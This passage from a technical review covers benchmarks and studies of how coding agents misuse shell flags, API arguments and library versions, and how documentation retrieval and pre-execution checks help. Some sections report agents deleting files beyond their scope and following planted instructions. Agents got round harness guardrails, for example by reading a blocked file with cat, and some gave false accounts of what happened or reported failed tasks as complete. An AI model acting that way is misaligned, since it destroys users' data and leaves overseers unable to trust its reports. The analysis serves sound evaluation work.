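The oldest shell benchmarks test single commands. NL2Bash, from 2018, pairs requests in English with Bash commands, and a 2020 competition used 9,305 of these pairs. The competition compared the programs and flags in a model's command with those in the reference command. This comparison can catch wrong flags, but it can also reject correct commands, because most shell tasks have several correct solutions. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) tested this scoring method on 300 pairs of equivalent commands, and it classed only 20% of them as equivalent.

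A later benchmark, InterCode, ran the commands and compared the results. It took 224 of its tasks from NL2Bash. Westenfelder and colleagues checked all 224 by hand and rejected 113 because the request was impossible or unclear, the reference command was wrong, the test environment lacked something, or the task was a duplicate. A model's failures on such a benchmark are therefore weak evidence about its ability.

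The InterCode-ALFA benchmark uses the NL2SH-ALFA dataset, which has 300 requests with two correct commands for each. It runs the model's command and a reference command in identical containers, then compares the file changes and printed output. The best model, GPT-4o, got 74% right. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its 26% error rate is not an estimate for current agents.

The researchers describe three kinds of failure: the wrong output format, a program that can't do the job, and invalid Bash syntax. None of these covers a valid command with a wrong flag. They come closest to measuring flag errors in a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, where they looked at the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) of the correct commands. The first token, which names the program, was on average about 10,000 times less probable than the ones after it. They conclude that the model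 has trouble choosing the program but, once it has the right one, probably gets the flags and arguments right too.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the models often put their answer in a formatted code block or added an explanation, which lowers the probability of the program's name as a first token regardless of the model's knowledge of programs. Extracting the command from the surrounding text raised the model's score from 46% to 53%, while forcing the answer to begin with a real program's name raised it only to 51%.

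In a separate test, the automatic grader behind these scores failed to recognise 17% of pairs of equivalent commands, so the scores may be too low. It rarely accepted a non-equivalent pair, but those pairs matched commands with the answers to other requests, which are much easier to tell apart than two commands that differ by one wrong flag.

One of the failures did resemble the incidents in earlier sections. Asked to remove empty folders, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct `find` command and then added this:

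`rm -f /dev/null 2>&1`

Deleting `/dev/null`, the special file that discards whatever a program writes to it, corrupted the test container. The model had probably seen many commands that end in `2>/dev/null` and combined the pieces wrongly.

### BashBench

*BashCoder-R1* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BashBench, a larger and newer benchmark with 773 single-line tasks and 179 tasks that need a longer script. Each answer goes through a syntax check, ShellCheck and a functional test, which runs the code in a temporary directory and checks the result.

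On the single-line tasks, seven models got the same score on the functional tests, 93.01%. Yu and colleagues explain that 54 of the 773 tests impose formatting or timing requirements that no model met. The seven models therefore passed the other 719. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 17% on InterCode-ALFA, and at most 49% with any of the researchers' aids. The tasks differ, but it is hard to believe that such a small model made no mistakes in 719 commands.

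The tests are probably too lenient. The even smaller Llama-3.2-1B passed 89.91% of the functional tests, although only 84.22% of its commands had valid syntax. At least 44 commands that bash couldn't parse must therefore have passed.

ShellCheck separates the models much better. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 93.01% of the single-line functional tests, but only 65.33% of its answers passed all three checks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the longer scripts, the corresponding figures were 91.06% and 56.42%. The paper's own model, BashCoder-R1, reached 90.04% on single-line tasks and 73.18% on scripts, after training that rewarded it for answers without ShellCheck warnings.

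These figures aren't error rates for flags, because a single warning is enough to fail the check and many warnings concern quoting or good practice. Some warnings do involve a flag, though. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a script to count lines by file type that passed the functional test but used `read` without `-r`. By default, `read` treats a backslash as an escape character and removes it, so the script might mishandle a file name that contains one, and the functional test didn't include such a name.

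### Whole tasks in a terminal

Newer benchmarks give the agent a container and a task that takes many commands, then check the final state. The best known is Merrill and colleagues' Terminal-Bench, whose tasks come from experts in each field. Eight leading models scored between 57.0% and 82.7% on version 2.0 in spring 2026.

*ReTerm* (2026), a paper about training agents to recover from mistakes, sorts errors on Terminal-Bench 2.0 into five types:

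| Type | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Planning | The agent misunderstood the requirements or chose the wrong strategy |
| Tool use | It used an invalid command or improper arguments |
| Implementation | It produced wrong or incomplete files |
| Verification | It failed to find errors by testing |
| Resource management | It ran out of time or turns, or lost track of the state |

Of the five error types, only tool-use errors correspond to false beliefs about commands. The paper's best agent recovered from these most often, and it recovered from at most 32% of the errors of each other type. This is probably because a program usually rejects an invalid flag with an error message, while a bad plan doesn't trigger one. Recovery rates don't show how common each type is, but they suggest that wrong commands account for a smaller share of failed tasks than of errors.

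Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TerminalWorld*, argue that experts writing benchmark tasks tend to write puzzles, and that a benchmark should use ordinary work. They started from 80,870 terminal sessions that developers had recorded and shared online. A language model turned each suitable recording into a task with a reference solution and tests. The automatic checks passed 1,530 tasks, and the researchers reviewed 200 by hand.

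On those 200 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 62.5%, GPT-5.5 passed 53.5%, and the weakest of the eight models passed 49.0%. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight. Their scores correlated only weakly with those on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (r = 0.20), though a correlation based on eight models is very uncertain. GPT-5.5 had scored close to 83% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the gap of about 30 points shows how much a failure rate depends on the choice of tasks.

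Measured success rates also depend on the test system. In the OpenHands harness, Opus 4.7 passed 45.0% of all tasks, but 57.3% of those it had a chance to attempt. The test system broke down before the agent could start the other tasks, so the lower figure counts the system's failures as the agent's.

In 55.3% of the failed runs, the agent never used a specialised program that appears in the reference solution. One agent spent 56 turns building the binary structure of a DjVu file (a format for scanned documents) by hand, although the two programs for this job, `cjb2` and `djvumake`, were already installed. Overlooking an installed program is the opposite of hallucinating an API.

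Missing programs did not necessarily cause 55.3% of the failures, because successful agents also approached tasks differently from the human developers. In a typical successful run, the agent's set of commands overlapped with the reference set by only 21.4%. Interpreting the 55.3% would require the same figure for successful runs. The comparison also ignores flags and arguments, so it can't show whether an agent used the right program in the wrong way.

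TerminalWorld also leaves out much of what went wrong in the incidents described earlier. Chu and colleagues removed recordings that contained destructive commands such as `rm -rf *` or that needed Windows. Their tests mostly check that the required files exist and have the right contents, so an agent that produced those files but also deleted an unrelated folder would probably pass.

To calculate an error rate per command, researchers would need a record of every command and its effect, which a pass rate doesn't provide. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls for traces that others can replay and for evidence about the process as well as the outcome. Researchers could use such traces to count wrong flags directly, including those the agent corrected.

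### API calls with the schema supplied

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can turn a request into the right function or API call. Its main method parses the model's call into its parts and compares them with a reference answer, without needing to run the function (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*).

In a simple example from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of part of the benchmark, a user has a die that shows a six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model receives this question and the definition of a function called `calc_binomial_probability`, which has three required arguments: the number of trials `n` and the number of successes `k`, both integers, and the probability of success `p`, a decimal.

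A developer's notes on BFCL, *bfcl guide*, list the checks in order. Applied to this question, they would give these results:

| Arguments in the call | Result |
|---|---|
| `n=20, k=5, p=0.6` | Passes |
| `n=20, k=5` | Fails, a required argument is missing |
| `n=20, k=5, p=0.6, sides=6` | Fails, the schema has no `sides` |
| `n="twenty", k=5, p=0.6` | Fails, wrong type |
| `n=20, k=5, p=60` | Fails, wrong value |

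In the last call, 60 has the right type, since BFCL accepts a whole number where the schema specifies a decimal. The call fails only because 60 isn't among the values the reference answer allows. A call to a function that wasn't provided fails before any of these checks.

BFCL also has a script that sorts errors into such categories. According to *Live API-Bench* (2025), which borrowed the script, each failed call gets only the first label that applies. A call with both a missing argument and a wrong value counts only as a missing argument, so the totals understate the number of wrong values.

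The schema lists the function's name, its arguments, and which of them are optional. An agent that writes an rsync command from memory has to recall the equivalent details or look them up, and it can get them wrong. A low error rate on BFCL therefore doesn't mean that a model would invent few flags. It also doesn't mean that the model knows what a call will do. For example, the PocketOS agent deleted a production database with a request that had the right name and a valid ID.

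Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models were very good at single calls but that tasks with many steps were harder. The remaining errors are often wrong argument values. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) breaks down the errors of three fine-tuned research models on 200 BFCL items that call for several functions. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 36% of the answers had the wrong number of calls, which is closer to a planning error. Another 7% to 10% had the right number of calls but a wrong function name or, more typically, a wrong argument value. Between 0% and 2% could not be parsed.

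BFCL's verdicts on the harder tasks can be unreliable. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 200 runs on the current version, BFCL v4, and the experts disagreed with 40 of the verdicts. Of 50 multi-turn tasks examined more closely, BFCL had marked 25 as failed. In 20 of those, the reason given was that the simulated system ended up in the wrong state, but some of the differences from the expected state were irrelevant to the task or only a matter of punctuation. With one verdict in five in doubt, a published failure rate of 10% or 20% might reflect the grader as much as the model.

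Vaghasiya and colleagues built an alternative that checks only the parts of the final state that matter. It gives the agent a limited chance to correct a failed call and records first-attempt success separately from success after a repair, as the arithmetic above requires. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 66 of the 70 tasks, and the experts agreed with every verdict.

BFCL also gives models no credit for asking for missing details. Some of its conversations begin with a request that lacks a necessary detail, which the user supplies later. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) documents that the benchmark's developers stopped scoring the incomplete turn in November 2024 and that the code was still the same in September 2026. The developers chose to test whether the model makes the right call once it has the information. That is reasonable, but it leaves untested whether the model asks or guesses, and the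 PocketOS agent's central mistake was deleting a volume on a guess.

### Defaults and negation

None of these benchmarks has a separate score for defaults or negation syntax, so there is no good estimate of how often agents get them wrong. *PluginEval* (2026) sorts function-calling errors more finely than most, into missing tools, missing arguments, wrong dates or times, and other incorrect values. If an agent left out an optional argument because it was wrong about the default, the error would presumably count as a missing argument, just as if the agent had forgotten it.

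A BFCL task about DNA analysis comes closest to a test of defaults. The function compares two sequences and has an optional argument, `mutation_type`, which defaults to `insertion`, so the model can leave it out when the user asks about an insertion. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write graders for such tasks, used this one. One model's grader treated the missing argument as an empty string and rejected a correct call. The grader's own tests didn't catch this because they never left the argument out. The only mistake about a default found here was therefore in the grader. The task can't show whether a model would have remembered the default, because the task description states it.

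A better test would be easy to build from the S3 example in the first section. The tester would give an agent the directory with five files, ask it to upload only the picture, and check which files arrive. Repeating the request with Rclone, where `--include` works differently, would show whether the agent knows each tool's rule or applies one rule to both. Testing each tool with and without its manual page would show whether errors come from poor recall or from misreading the manual.

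### The 290 reports

Benchmarks miss most of the damage that worries users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were GitHub issues (205), and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. The reports involve 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61).

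Not every report describes an accident. The researchers classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. These are the main causes, and a report can have more than one:

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deletes files it was supposed to archive |
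| Wrong scope | 50 | Deletes the whole project instead of only its own files |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Fails to escape a tilde and deletes the home directory |
| Instructions not followed | 56 | Skips a rule, or loses it when the harness shortens a long session |
| Planted instructions | 21 | Follows an attacker's text in a file or web page |
| Failed guardrails | 147 | Uses `cat` to read a file that the harness had blocked |

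"Incorrect tool use", the closest match to a false belief about a command, appears in only 9% of the reports. One of them is a case where malformed quoting wiped an entire drive. The true share may be higher, because it's often unclear from a short public report whether an agent deleted too much because it misread the request or because it misunderstood the command. The PocketOS deletion is hard to classify for the same reason. Still, wrong goals and failed guardrails seem to appear in far more of these reports than bad syntax does.

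Zhong and colleagues also examined what happened after the 207 incidents and attacks. Of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account of what had happened in another 11%. Of the cases where the outcome of recovery was known, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. In response, they propose a new kind of filesystem, which a later section describes.

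The reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many commands, sessions or users they came from. If the 158 incidents came from a million users, that would be one incident for every 6,300 people. If only one victim in a hundred posted a public report, it would be one for every 63. Both the million and the one in a hundred are guesses, and the study doesn't contain the information needed to choose between the two rates.

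The shares within the sample have a similar problem. People are more likely to write about a lost drive than about a file in the wrong folder, and they can't report damage they haven't noticed. Loud failures that the agent fixed are almost absent, since few people would file a bug report about them. The counts for each product don't show which product is safer either. Claude Code has more than three times as many reports as GitHub's Copilot, which has 28, but it may have run far more commands, or its users may be quicker to open an issue on GitHub.

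## Invented and outdated library calls, and what documentation retrieval changes

A coding agent usually gets no definitions of the functions it may call, unlike a model in the Berkeley benchmark. It often writes the names and arguments of functions from libraries (packages of ready-made code) and cloud services from memory. It sometimes calls functions that don't exist, or calls real ones the way an older version worked. The obvious remedy is documentation retrieval, which means finding the relevant manual text and giving it to the model before it writes the call. Experiments suggest that this helps a lot with rare and new functions, and less when the model is confident but wrong about a function.

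### Why models get calls wrong

Microsoft's cloud product Service Fabric has a function called `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, gave Google's CodeGemma-7B unfinished code with the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment". The model called `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which does not exist. Its training data contained few or no examples of the real function, so it built a name from the words of the comment. This is a reasonable way to guess, since most names in such libraries are built like that.

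Arguments go wrong in the same way, even in common functions. Amazon's `complete_lifecycle_action` accepts `LifecycleHookName` and `LifecycleActionToken`. The same model passed it a `LifecycleHookToken`.

The third cause is the mix of versions in the training data, which affects libraries as well as command-line tools. A model may have seen an old form of a call thousands of times and the new form rarely. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. The model set the smoothing with `bw=1.5`, but that version uses `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead.

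### A missing function and a changed default

A call to a function that doesn't exist raises an error only when the line runs. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, point out that invented parameters get past linters, which check code without running it. If the bad call is in code that handles rare errors, the agent may finish without running that call.

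A changed default causes no error at all. On 21 January 2026 the developers of pandas, Python's main library for tables, released version 3.0.0. According to pandas' *What’s new in 3.0.0* (2026), the default value of `observed` in the `groupby` function is now true. The release notes include a table with four rows:

| key1 | values |
|---|---|
| a | 1 |
| a | 2 |
| b | 3 |
| b | 4 |

The column `key1` allows three categories, a, b and c, but no row has a c. Suppose that the categories are shops and the values are sales. An agent writes this line to add up the sales of each shop, and then takes the average of the totals:

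`totals = df.groupby("key1")["values"].sum()`

| | pandas 2 | pandas 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total for a | 3 | 3 |
| Total for b | 7 | 7 |
| Total for c | 0 | No row |
| Average of the totals | 10 / 3 ≈ 3.33 | 10 / 2 = 5 |

`groupby` includes categories that have no rows when `observed` is false and leaves them out when it is true, so the shop that sold nothing disappears and the average rises by half. The program runs normally in both versions. From version 2.1, pandas displayed a warning that the default would change, so people who upgraded in steps had a chance to notice, but an agent that writes new code for pandas 3 from its memory of pandas 2 gets no warning.

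While the change was pending, n-splv (2023) complained to the developers that keeping the empty categories now took a second `groupby` and a `reindex`. Writing `observed=False` in the call is shorter and gives the same totals in both versions. An agent that always wrote out such arguments would be safe from changed defaults, but it would have to know which arguments matter. Version 3.0 changed other defaults too. According to pandas' *Migration Guides*, a new table now copies the NumPy array it is built from, so changing the array afterwards no longer changes the table.

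### CloudAPIBench

The main early experiment on retrieval used CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks that Jain and colleagues built. Each task imports an Amazon or Microsoft cloud library, describes the next step in a comment, and stops just before the API call, which the model then writes. The researchers scored each call by testing whether it worked with a dummy function that had the same parameters as the real one. This test catches wrong names and wrong or missing arguments, but it misses calls that match the parameters and do the wrong thing.

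They also counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code used to train models. They called a function rare if it appears at most 10 times and common if it appears more than 100 times. In these now outdated results, GPT-4o, the best model tested, wrote valid calls for 93.7% of the tasks with common functions and 38.6% of those with rare ones. Of its failures on rare functions, 53% were calls to something that doesn't exist, 34% misused the right function, and 13% used a real but unsuitable one.

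The retrieval system uses the model's first attempt as a search query, adds the documentation it finds to the prompt, and prompts the model again. In one test, the researchers ensured that the system always found the right page and varied how much of it the model received. StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, wrote valid calls in 41.8% of all tasks without help. The function's name alone raised this to 52.7%, and a list of the required and optional arguments raised it to 86.8%. The full documentation was 13 times as long as the list but added only two more percentage points.

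Search engines don't always find the right page, so the researchers also tested one that they had set to find it half the time. These are GPT-4o's results:

| | Common functions | Rare functions |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7% | 38.6% |
| Documentation for every call | 54.6% | 47.9% |
| Documentation only when in doubt | 94.1% | 55.4% |

With documentation for every call, the model did better on rare functions and much worse on common ones. It could write the common calls correctly without documentation, but half the time the search returned a page about a different function, and the model often followed that page instead. For StarCoder2-3B, the search had to return the right page more than 80% of the time before retrieval stopped making results on common functions worse.

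Under the rule in the last row, the system retrieves documentation if the function in the model's first attempt is missing from an index of real functions, or if the model gave any part of the function's name a probability below 0.8. With GPT-4o, this led to a search in 3.4% of the tasks with common functions and 50.6% of those with rare ones. StarCoder2-3B did worse on rare functions with only the index check than with constant retrieval, because it sometimes misused a function that exists, which the index check does not detect.

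Newer models are probably harder to mislead with a wrong page, and an agent can also search again. But the rule has a gap that better models alone don't close. In the pandas example, `groupby` is in the index and any model would write its name with near certainty, so neither condition would trigger a search. The model would have to be unsure about `observed`, which doesn't appear in the call.

Checking the finished call may help more than choosing when to retrieve documentation. *Mitigating API Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, a master's project by Mali (2026), reports a pass rate of 96.6% when a validator checked the code and the model repaired what the validator rejected. Adding selective documentation raised the rate to 98.63%, at 1.16 times the original cost.

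### Library versions

*GitChameleon 2.0* contains 328 Python problems that each name a library and a version, and it tests each solution by running it with that version. The versions were all released between 2014 and 2023, so the models had probably seen most of them in training. The leading models of early 2025 still solved only 48% to 51% of the problems.

Misra and colleagues compared giving models retrieved documentation with showing them the error from running their first attempt against a short test. Documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%, while the error raised it to 63.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained more from the error. The comparison favours error messages because the model got a second attempt and learned something about the tests. Retrieval was also at a disadvantage because the search found only about half of the relevant pages in a collection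 of just 536. Still, for mistakes that produce an error message, the result suggests that an agent often does well to run the code before reading the documentation.

Even a model that has the right documentation page may not follow it. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries made after the 11 models they tested were trained. Each model received a description of one change and had to write an example that used it. About 75% of the examples made some use of the change, and 42.55% of those ran. With the full documentation, the figures rose to 93% and 66.36%. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code against the documentation raised the share that ran to about 74%.

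These models had more trouble with modified functions than with new functions or replacements for deprecated ones, which developers have marked for removal. This makes sense because a new function has no earlier version for the model to have learned, while most of what it learned about a familiar function is still right when only one parameter has changed. The models in this study are small or old, and the strongest is GPT-4o mini, because the researchers needed changes that the models could not have seen. Ashik and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Wang and others, which found that models used deprecated functions in 25% to 38% of cases across eight Python libraries.

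*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, with roughly 125,000 test items. It separated functions whose signature (the list of parameters and defaults) stayed the same in all versions from functions that developers had added, removed or modified. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 on the stable functions and 86.1 on the changing ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. These gaps are much smaller than the failure rates in *GitChameleon 2.0*, but that benchmark contains only problems about changes, so the results aren't directly comparable.

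Telling the models which version to write for changed their answers but didn't make them more accurate. Giving them a description of the required function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The description left out the function's name and mainly explained what the missing call was supposed to do, which the surrounding code doesn't always make clear. Some of the gain must therefore come from a clearer task, so the result only partly supports Cipollone and colleagues' claim that documentation works.

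When the models chose a wrong function, they rarely chose one from another version and more often chose a popular function that exists in most versions. The benchmark counts this as an error, though the code may still work. The mixing of versions was more visible when a model had to write out a function's parameters from memory. Generally, 6% to 14% of those answers belonged to a different version. The models worked without extended reasoning or tools. Reasoning raised the scores of the three models that the researchers retested, but the models still had more trouble with changed functions in newer releases.

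*LibEvoBench* counts a function as stable if its signature keeps the same parameters and defaults, even if its behaviour changes. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) introduces VersionExec, a benchmark that should catch more of these cases because it includes functions whose behaviour changed and runs the model's code with the older version of the library.

### Requests for things that don't exist

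Sometimes the false belief comes from the user, who asks for a package or flag that doesn't exist. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 requests that no code can satisfy and gave them to 17 models with downloadable weights. Some requests ask for a mathematical impossibility and others for an invented package, function or compiler flag. The models wrote code that relied on the impossible thing in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. Most of the remaining answers were sensible corrections, such as fixing a misspelled name. Vaughan (2026), in a blog post also called *Refusing the Impossible*, reports 60% and 27% from an earlier version of the study, which tested 12 models.

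The models wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 requests that had a solution. When a request had no solution, the best model still wrote code for it 23% of the time and the worst 90%. Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical impossibilities, but only somewhat better at recognising invented names. Across all models, 94% of the requests for a nonexistent JavaScript package with a plausible name led to code that used it, compared with 14% of those for a misspelled real package.

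One request was for `-Zsecure-runtime`, a flag that doesn't exist in `rustc`, the Rust compiler, and 16 of the 17 models went along with it. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B explained that the flag was unstable and needed the "nightly" version of the compiler, and added installation commands and a troubleshooting table. All real flags that begin with `-Z` do need the nightly version, and the standard compiler rejects anything starting with `-Z`. An agent that tried the invented flag on the standard compiler would therefore get an error that seemed to confirm the explanation. It would find out that the flag doesn't exist only after installing the nightly version.

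The 54% doesn't measure how often coding agents invent things, because the researchers supplied the false names, the models couldn't run or look up anything, and none of the leading commercial models took part. Vaughan cites a study by Churilov that is closer to normal use, in which five frontier models invented package names at rates between 4.62% and 6.10%. All five invented the same 127 names. An attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it, and the package then installs without an error.

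An invented package name can also happen to match an unrelated package. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended `pip install pywfm` to read files from an oscilloscope, but `pywfm` is a machine-learning tool from 2015, so checking that the name was registered would not have caught the error.

The wording of the request mattered too. Requests that began "For our internal docs" led to impossible code in 64% of cases, compared with 43% for those that began "I'm learning". Each request was worded only one way, so some of the gap may come from differences between the requests themselves, though it remained after the researchers controlled for the type of request. Tasks for coding agents tend to sound like the first kind. In 19% of the cases where a model wrote impossible code, it first mentioned that what the user asked for might not exist. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a tool could hold back the code when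 the model expresses such a doubt. This seems worth trying because it needs no documentation.

### From a query to the right page

A retrieval system has to form a query, pick the right version of the documentation, select a passage, and get the model to use it.

An invented function name makes a good search query. The false `get_latest_upgrade_details` shares the words "get" and "upgrade" with the real function, so a keyword search can match on those words. According to Communications of the ACM, De-Hallucinator, a technique by Aryaz Eghbali and Michael Pradel, looks for functions in the project with names similar to the invented one and adds them to the prompt. Searching by name is less useful when the model has chosen a real function that doesn't fit the task, because the search will return the page for that function.

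The easiest way to get documentation for the right version is to take it from the installed program, which for command-line tools usually means running `--help` or reading the manual page with `man`. The benchmarks above all test code libraries or web services, so they don't measure how much either helps. Help text can omit important details about how a flag or argument behaves. `find --help` lists `-delete` among the available actions, but the warning against putting it first is in the manual. `rsync --help` likewise lists the flags but doesn't explain the trailing slash. Help text is good for checking that a flag exists, and developers can extract a list of flags from it automatically, but an agent needs the manual to understand scope and order of evaluation.

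Local documentation can also describe the wrong program. If an agent on a Mac runs `man sed` and then sends a `sed` command to a Linux server through ssh, it will have read about FreeBSD's version. Bash normally runs its own built-in `echo`, which `help echo` covers, but `man echo` describes a separate program. Many container images leave out manual pages to save space. Asking for help can also cause harm. If a script called `cleanup.sh` doesn't check its arguments, `./cleanup.sh --help` runs the cleanup.

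The results from CloudAPIBench favour retrieving a short list of arguments over the whole documentation page. That advice suits invented calls, but the list gave only the names of the arguments and whether they were required. The model would also need the default values to get the pandas example right. Python's `help` function shows them because it prints the signature of the installed version.

An agent can sometimes do without documentation because it can read the code. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) tested short descriptions of source files and found that they helped when the agent couldn't load the source and were redundant when it could. For example, an agent can open the installed copy of pandas to see what `groupby` does. Documentation is worth more for a cloud service such as Railway, because the relevant code runs on the provider's servers, where the agent can't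 read it.

### Skills and bundled documentation

Many harnesses now support skills, which are folders of instructions on a particular subject. The model sees a short description of each skill and loads the rest if it decides that it needs it. A project can also have a file called `AGENTS.md`, which the harness includes in every prompt. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares the two. Vercel develops Next.js, a framework for building websites, and tested agents on functions that were new in version 16:

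| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| A skill with the documentation | 53% |
| The skill, and instructions to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in `AGENTS.md` | 100% |

The skill alone made no difference because the agents never loaded it in 56% of cases. The Decoder explains that when the index is in every prompt, the agent doesn't have to decide whether to load it. The index took up only 8 kilobytes because it just lists where the documentation is, and the agent then opens the right file.

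Vercel wrote both the documentation and the tests, so a perfect score is weak evidence about other tools. mcp.directory's *CLAUDE.md vs AGENTS.md vs Skills* notes that two other evaluations from early 2026 reached different conclusions. But all 12 combinations of model and harness in Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, tested on 21 tasks in March 2026, did better with the bundled documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 71% to 100%, and Kimi K2.5, the weakest, from 19% to 52%. Since one task is worth almost five points, the small gains among the top scorers are uncertain.

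Next.js now includes its documentation in the package that developers install, so the documentation always matches the installed version. It also adds a block to `AGENTS.md` with the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know", which tells the agent to read the relevant guide before writing code. Next.js used to offer documentation search tools through an MCP server as well, but retired them in version 16.3, when it expanded the bundled files. That suggests its developers found local files more useful, but they may have had other reasons.

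Including a documentation index in every prompt works for one framework. At the same size per library, a project with a hundred libraries would need 800 kilobytes, or around 200,000 tokens, which would fill much or all of many models' context windows before the agent had read any of the project. For most tools, then, the agent has to look up documentation as needed, and at present the model usually chooses when.

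### Not knowing when to look

Coding agents don't often choose to consult documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 557 real coding-agent sessions and found 2,034 cases where an agent tried to recover from a failure. The agent turned to documentation first in 5.4% of them. API references made up only 1.3% of the documentation that agents read or wrote, far behind instruction files and the agents' own notes.

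This may be reasonable, since an error message is often a faster guide than the documentation. But all of those 2,034 cases began with a failure that the agent could see. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't know a function has changed will use the old form, and if that still runs, neither running the program nor a static check will give the agent a reason to open the manual. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume without reading Railway's documentation, and its request raised no error either.

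Even a strange result may not lead an agent to correct a false belief. *Agent-Diff* (2026) tests agents on the APIs of business software, including the file-storage service Box. In July 2025, after most of the tested models had been trained, Box introduced "hubs" for organising content. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature called collections, got empty responses, and reported that it had completed the task. With documentation, it used the new functions and succeeded. Across the benchmark, documentation seems to have helped most with functions the models could not have known.

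Retrieving documentation doesn't help if the page is missing or out of date. PyTorch has had a public type, `torch.Size`, since its earliest releases, but the official documentation didn't include it until version 2.4, in July 2024. Railway's API page still described volume deletion as permanent months after the company had added a grace period. A retrieval system working correctly would have returned that page, and the agent would have wrongly believed that deletion was permanent.

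When no page describes a behaviour, an agent can test the call on a small example. The four-row table shows in a second whether `groupby` keeps empty categories, regardless of the version or the manual. A scratch directory with three files is enough to test most `find` and `rsync` commands. But an agent that is sure of a command has no more reason to test it than to look it up, so if either should happen before a risky command, the harness has to require it.

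## Checking flags and arguments before a command runs

A harness can check every command before it runs, even when the agent has no doubts about it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi tested a checker for shell commands that needs no second model and takes a few milliseconds. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands in his benchmark and wrongly marked 10.0% of the valid ones as invalid. But the benchmark doesn't include commands whose flags exist but do something the agent didn't intend, and such commands caused much of the damage in the incidents above.

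### Three checks

Suppose an agent wants to copy files without replacing any that already exist, and writes this:

`rsync -av --skip-existing src/ backup/`

The first check is `bash -n`, which makes bash read a command without running it and report syntax errors, such as an unclosed quotation mark. The `rsync` command passes this check. The second check uses `which` to find out whether `rsync` is installed. The third compares the command's flags with a list the checker extracted from the program's `--help` and `-h` output and its manual page. The list doesn't contain `--skip-existing`, because the real flag is `--ignore-existing`, so the checker raises an alarm. The checker keeps separate lists for subcommands such as `git commit`, and it lets a command through if it couldn't extract any flags for the program.

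In this example the check gains little, since rsync would have rejected the flag anyway. It helps more when a line contains several commands:

`mkdir --recursive archive; mv report.txt archive`

Suppose an agent tries to create a folder and move a report into it with `mkdir --recursive archive; mv report.txt archive`. `mkdir` has no `--recursive` flag, so it stops with an error. Bash still runs `mv`, which renames the report to `archive` because there is no folder with that name. The line exits with zero because `mv` succeeded. Checking the whole line before running any of it would prevent this.

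### The benchmark of 9,930 commands

Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from tldr, a collection of examples written by people. He then altered commands in four ways to produce 1,986 invalid ones of each kind. The full set has 9,930 commands that use 482 programs.

| Error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Program doesn't exist | 100% |
| Broken syntax | 100% |
| Invalid long flag | 91.6% |
| Invalid short flag | 91.6% |
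| All four | 95.8% |

The syntax and program checks together caught half of all the errors and raised no false alarms. The share is half because, by design, half of the invalid commands have that kind of error. The flag check raised all 198 false alarms, each for a flag that the program accepted but the checker had failed to extract from the help text.

About 30% of these false alarms involved a single dash followed by several characters, which is ambiguous because `-abc` can be one flag or three. When the checker skipped these strings, false alarms fell from 10.0% to 7.0% of valid commands. It still caught 95.8% of the errors, but only because none of the invented flags had this form. In real use, it would miss an invented option for `find`, whose options are nearly all words with a single dash.

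Althoubi recommends blocking a command only if it fails the syntax or program check, and giving the agent a warning it can override if a flag is unknown. This is sensible, although even those two checks can be wrong outside the benchmark. `which` doesn't find aliases or shell functions, and `bash -n` rejects incomplete commands.

### How independent the answers are

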